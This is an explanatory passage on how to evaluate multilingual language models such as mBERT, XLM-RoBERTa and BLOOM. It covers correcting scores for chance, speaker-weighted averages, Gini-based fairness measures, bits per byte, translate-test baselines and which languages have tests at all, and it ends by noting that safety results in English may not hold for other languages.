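A model may also give the right answer in the wrong language. Jiang and colleagues trained mBERT further on sentences that mixed Greek and English names. Its accuracy on Greek questions was 9.3% when they accepted only Greek answers and 18.4% when they also accepted English ones. For example, it completed a Greek sentence about category theory with the English word "mathematics". A standard probe would count that fact as missing, even though the model gave the right answer in English.

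Gaber and colleagues' ratio is less vulnerable to these problems because it uses the same questions to compare two ways of learning a fact. Confusing Arabic questions would make facts harder to recall whether the model learned them from Arabic or English documents. Poor wording could make the estimate less precise, but it can't easily explain why the Arabic documents helped so much more.

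## How should evaluations account for uneven coverage?

mBERT averages 66.3% on XNLI. The average would be 71.2% if each language counted in proportion to its speakers, and 63.5% if the test included two more languages that Google left out of pretraining. An average is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which languages it includes and how much each one counts. Readers also need to know what a model could score by guessing, and how well a simpler method does on the same questions.

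### How much of a score is guesswork?

A model that guesses on XNLI gets 33.3%, so only the other 66.7 points can reflect ability. The share of the possible gain that a model achieves is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}$$

| | English | Swahili | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, accuracy | 82.1% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| mBERT, share of possible gain | 73% | 26% | 50% |
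| XLM-RoBERTa (larger), accuracy | 89.1% | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (larger), share of possible gain | 84% | 61% | 71% |

mBERT seems 61% as good in Swahili as in English by raw accuracy, but it is only 35% as good by share of the possible gain.

Correcting for chance matters even more when an average combines tests with different chance levels. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) uses three English tests that professionals translated into African languages: XNLI, four-option exam questions, and maths problems with no answer options. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ averaged 21.7 in the African languages, about two-thirds of its 31.4 in English. A model that guessed on the first two tests and got every maths problem wrong would average 19.4. BLOOMZ scored 2.3 points above that level in the African languages and 12.0 points above it in English, so it did about a fifth as well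 by this measure in the African languages.

A score slightly above chance may still reflect luck. In *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) translated part of XNLI into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which XLM-RoBERTa covers. After fine-tuning in English, the Base model averaged 38.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Each language had about 750 questions, so a model that guessed could easily score 3 points above or below chance. The scores for Aymara (36.1%) and Rarámuri (36.4%) are therefore no evidence that the model did better than guessing.

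Random guessing can also be too low a baseline. When Ebrahimi and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair, most models still scored above the 33.3% expected by chance. The wording of the second sentence sometimes reveals the answer, a flaw inherited from the English original. A model that sees only the second sentence is therefore a better baseline.

### Which languages count, and how much?

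The next table shows recalculated XNLI averages for two models. The speaker weights come mostly from Ethnologue's 2026 estimates, which include second-language speakers.

| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa Base |
|---|---|---|
| 15 XNLI languages, equal weights | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 XNLI languages, weighted by speakers | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| With uncovered languages, equal weights | 63.5% | 61.1% |
| With uncovered languages, weighted by speakers | 70.8% | 78.4% |

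Weighting by speakers raises both averages, mainly because English gets 27% of the weight and both models perform best in it. That share is debatable, because three quarters of English speakers learned it as a second language and many of them would probably rather use their first language.

The uncovered languages are the ten from the Americas for XLM-RoBERTa Base, and Odia and Assamese for mBERT. *IndicXNLI* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Kunchukuttan, 2022), which machine-translated XNLI into 11 Indian languages, reports that mBERT scored 34% in Odia and 51% in Assamese.

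In the third row, mBERT has a higher average than XLM-RoBERTa Base only because the two averages include different languages. XLM-RoBERTa covers Odia and Assamese, and Aggarwal and colleagues report that it scores 67% and 65% on them. Averages are comparable only if they include the same languages.

Adding the ten American languages lowers XLM-RoBERTa Base's equal-weight average by 15 points but its speaker-weighted average by only 0.2. Together, those languages have roughly 20 million speakers, most of whom speak Quechua or Guarani. A speaker-weighted average can therefore hide near-total failure in many small languages.

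### Published measures of fairness

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, reduced the choice of weights to one number, τ. They divide a system's score in language *l* by the best possible score to get its utility, $u_l$. If the language has $n_l$ speakers, the overall measure is

$$M_\tau=\sum_l d_l\,u_l,\qquad d_l=\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

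The weights follow the same formula as temperature sampling, with the number of speakers in place of the amount of text. Setting τ = 1 counts every speaker equally, and τ = 0 counts every language equally. With τ = 0.5, mBERT averages 68.7% on the 15 XNLI languages, about halfway between its averages at τ = 0 and τ = 1.

Choosing τ means judging whose needs to prioritise. With τ = 1, the largest gains would come from improving performance in Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near 0 favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

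Blasi and colleagues' measure covers about 6,500 languages and counts any language without a test as zero. Perfect scores in all 15 XNLI languages would therefore give only 0.23% when every language has equal weight (τ = 0). They also use raw XNLI accuracy as the utility, so a model that guesses at random would score about 0.33 in any language that has a test. Translating XNLI into another language would therefore raise the measure even if no model understood that language.

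*GlobalBench* (2023) reports results with both τ = 1 and τ = 0, so readers don't have to accept one set of weights. But it uses the best system submitted for each language, so its averages describe the field as a whole rather than any single model.

A weighted average does not show how unequal the scores are. For that, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, borrowed the Gini coefficient from research on income. For *n* languages with scores $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

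$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient of a model's scores is 0 if all languages score the same and close to 1 if one language out of many has all the points. One evaluation applied it to English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, counting untested languages as zero. The larger XLM-RoBERTa averaged 78.7% on XNLI across the three languages that had tests, but its Gini coefficient was 0.88.

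Khanuja and colleagues found that this coefficient hardly changed from model to model, and concluded that no model had reduced the inequality between languages. But nearly all of the coefficient's value comes from missing tests. If a model did equally well in every tested language and got zero in the rest, the coefficient would equal the share of languages without a test.

| Task | Languages with a test, out of 23 | Gini from missing tests alone | Gini for the larger XLM-RoBERTa |
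|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out names | 10 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Question answering | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| XNLI | 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

No model could have lowered these figures by much. The coefficient is more useful for comparing models on languages that all have tests. On the 15 XNLI languages, it falls from 0.13 for mBERT to 0.05 for the larger XLM-RoBERTa when each language is scored by its share of the possible gain over guessing. With raw accuracy, mBERT's figure would be only 0.07, because the points available by guessing make the languages look more alike.

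The Gini coefficient also involves a value judgement. It ignores how many people speak each language, and it would improve if a model got worse at English. A model that scored 33.3% in every language would have a perfect coefficient of 0, so the coefficient is useful only alongside the model's average score.

### What to report with each score

An evaluator should name the exact release of the model. The mBERT scores in the XLM-RoBERTa paper come from the cased release, which covers Thai, but the paper labels the model as covering 102 languages. A reader who trusted that label would think Thai was absent from pretraining and take mBERT's 55.8% in Thai as transfer to an unseen language.

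The two releases also perform differently. Google reported 63.8% in Chinese and 62.1% in Arabic for the uncased release, while Wu and Dredze got 69.3% and 64.9% from the cased one. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their model only as "cased/uncased", but the size they give, 167 million parameters, fits the uncased release better. Neither release covers Odia or Assamese, so the ambiguity doesn't affect those two results.

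Other details prevent other mistakes:

| Detail to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Amount of training text in the language | Expecting BLOOM to handle Chitumbuka because it is on the language list |
| Accidental text in the language | Crediting BLOOM's German entirely to transfer from other languages |
| Language of the fine-tuning examples | Blaming pretraining for a weakness that comes from fine-tuning |
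| Language of the instructions | Assuming that people can use BLOOMZ entirely in Thai, when it mostly needed English instructions |
| Number of test questions | Mistaking luck for ability |
| Score in each language | Missing a failure that the average hides |

The language of the fine-tuning examples can greatly affect a model's score. When Khanuja and colleagues fine-tuned the larger XLM-RoBERTa to pick out names, its speaker-weighted score across the 23 languages was 61.2 with 20,000 English examples and 74.4 with only 5,000 Hindi ones. Most of these languages are related to Hindi.

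Separate scores for each language can also change the conclusion. Ebrahimi and colleagues continued XLM-RoBERTa Base's pretraining on text in each of their ten languages, which raised average accuracy from 38.5% to 43.7%. Much of that gain came from Quechua, where accuracy rose from 37.2% to 61.8%, and Guarani, where it rose from 39.5% to 52.4%. Accuracy did not improve for Otomí or Bribri.

### Would a single-language model do better?

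Whether a score of 60% in a small language is good depends on what a model trained only on that language would score. Few small languages had such a model until *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,154 of them, covering 350 languages. The largest have 125 million parameters, and each was trained on at most 1 GB of text, adjusted for how many bytes the language needs to express the same content.

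The Goldfish models predicted text better than the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 32 of BLOOM's 46 languages. Even a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, beat BLOOM in 20 of them, so a language's presence on BLOOM's list is weak evidence that BLOOM predicts it well.

The better results of the single-language Goldfish models don't prove that sharing a model with other languages harmed BLOOM, because the Goldfish models often had far more text in the language being tested. BLOOM's training data included only 0.07 MB of Akan, a language of Ghana, for example. To isolate the effect of sharing, an evaluator would have to train both models on the same text in that language.

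The Goldfish models' advantage also depends on the task. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50%, they averaged 78.8% and the smallest BLOOM model averaged 64.2%. On reading comprehension, both were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither is a useful baseline there.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also change which model scores higher. Conneau and colleagues compared single-language BERTs with a multilingual model in seven languages, with all the models pretrained on web text. The single-language models, fine-tuned on translated examples in their own languages, averaged 77.5% on XNLI. The multilingual model averaged 76.2% when fine-tuned only in English, but 80.0% when fine-tuned on the examples in all seven languages.

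### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Perplexity per token is a poor way to compare models that split text differently. Suppose two models assign the same sentence a probability of $2^{-60}$, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. The first has a perplexity of $2^{60/10}=64$ and the second $2^{60/20}=8$. The second looks far better, although the two predicted the sentence equally well.

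Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models score 60/40 = 1.5, and lower is better. The measure suits next-token models such as BLOOM, which assign a probability to a whole text. It is less suitable for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. The score can also be misleadingly low for a tokenizer that replaces rare characters with an unknown token, because that token is easier to predict than the right character.

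Bits per byte can compare two models in Khmer, but not one model's performance in Khmer and English. Khmer takes about 3.9 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, so a model that assigned a sentence the same probability in both languages would score about 3.9 times lower in Khmer. Comparing total bits on translations of the same sentences removes this effect.

Chang and colleagues also compared probabilities for whole stretches of text rather than single tokens. They gave each model the first half of a passage and measured how well it predicted the second half, because a multilingual model would otherwise score worse at the start, before it had enough text to identify the language.

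### Would translating the test into English work better?

People can avoid a model's weakness in their language by translating the question into English first. If that works better than asking in the original language, the model can do the task but has trouble with the language.

| | Asked directly | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Odia XNLI | 34% | 60% |
| mBERT, Assamese XNLI | 51% | 62% |
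| BLOOMZ (7 billion), African XNLI | 39.4% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), African maths problems | 3.9% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, average of three African tests | 58.3 | 49.1 |

Llama 3 could solve about a third of the maths problems, but rarely when they were in the African languages. Translation lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, probably because the model already handled the originals better than the translation system did.

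The two mBERT results may overstate the benefit of translating questions into English. Aggarwal and colleagues machine-translated the Odia and Assamese questions from English, so translating them back is probably easier than translating sentences a person wrote.

Conneau and colleagues found that translating XNLI test examples into English for an English-only BERT worked better than using mBERT directly, but worse than using the larger XLM-RoBERTa. This was true for Swahili and the 13 other non-English languages. Part of the English-only BERT's lead over mBERT may come from size, since its English score of 88.8% means it was probably the larger version of BERT.

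The comparison is informative only if the translations are usable. Ebrahimi and colleagues built systems to translate their ten languages into Spanish, and none scored above 0.2 BLEU out of 100. A low score on translations this poor is not evidence about the model that answers the questions. Surprisingly, bad translations were still useful for training. When the researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa Base on examples translated into each language, its average rose from 38.5% to 49.1%, even though those translations scored at most 3.3 BLEU.

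### Translated or locally written questions?

Translated tests use the same questions in every language, so differences in score are easier to interpret. But they measure knowledge of the topics their original authors chose, and the MultiLoKo results showed that scores on local and translated questions can differ widely.

Test builders can reduce this problem by choosing what to translate. Adelani and colleagues used only five exam subjects they considered international, among them microeconomics and elementary mathematics. That makes the comparison with English fairer, but the test can't measure what a model knows about life in Nigeria or Ethiopia. Ebrahimi and colleagues translated only conversations, letters and phone calls, partly so that translators would not have to leave many words in Spanish. Their questions may therefore be easier than the rest of XNLI.

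The translation method may also affect scores. mBERT scored 60.0% on XNLI's Hindi questions, which people translated, and 67% on the machine-translated ones in *IndicXNLI*. Different releases and fine-tuning runs could explain some of the gap, so it is only weak evidence that machine-translated questions are easier.

Human translation of test questions may cost less than one would expect from Aggarwal and colleagues' argument that human translation into 11 languages would have been impractical. Adelani and colleagues paid about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria for 1,020 XNLI pairs. At those rates, all 7,500 pairs would cost roughly $2,600 to $4,000 per language, though finding translators can be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

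Software that checks translations also has coverage gaps. Adelani and colleagues used a model to rate each translation from 0 to 1. Most translations in about 13 languages scored between 0.7 and 1, but those in Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged about 0.5. The model had not learned those three languages, so its low ratings did not necessarily mean the translations were bad, and human reviewers had to check them.

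### Which languages have tests at all?

Tests that are easier to build tend to cover more languages. Blasi and colleagues found published results in more than 630 languages for speech synthesis, about 140 for producing the right form of a word, 17 for question answering and 15 for XNLI. By 2023, according to *GlobalBench*, the best-covered task was picking out names, with tests in languages spoken by 59% of the world's population.

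Swahili is the only African language in XNLI, and Adelani and colleagues found that models generally did better in Swahili than in the other African languages they tested. Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which each had less than 50 million characters of available text, had the lowest scores. An XNLI average therefore overstates how well a model works for African users.

The supply of models is uneven too. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compared the number of language models for each language with its number of speakers, and found that the languages with disproportionately many models were overwhelmingly European. National wealth does not fully explain the gap, since every language of the United States and Australia other than English was among those left behind.

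Safety tests should also report results separately for each language. GPT-4.1 was much worse in African languages than in English at judging whether one sentence implies another. A model that misreads ordinary sentences may also misread a dangerous request, so a good safety score in English does not establish that the model is safe in Yoruba.
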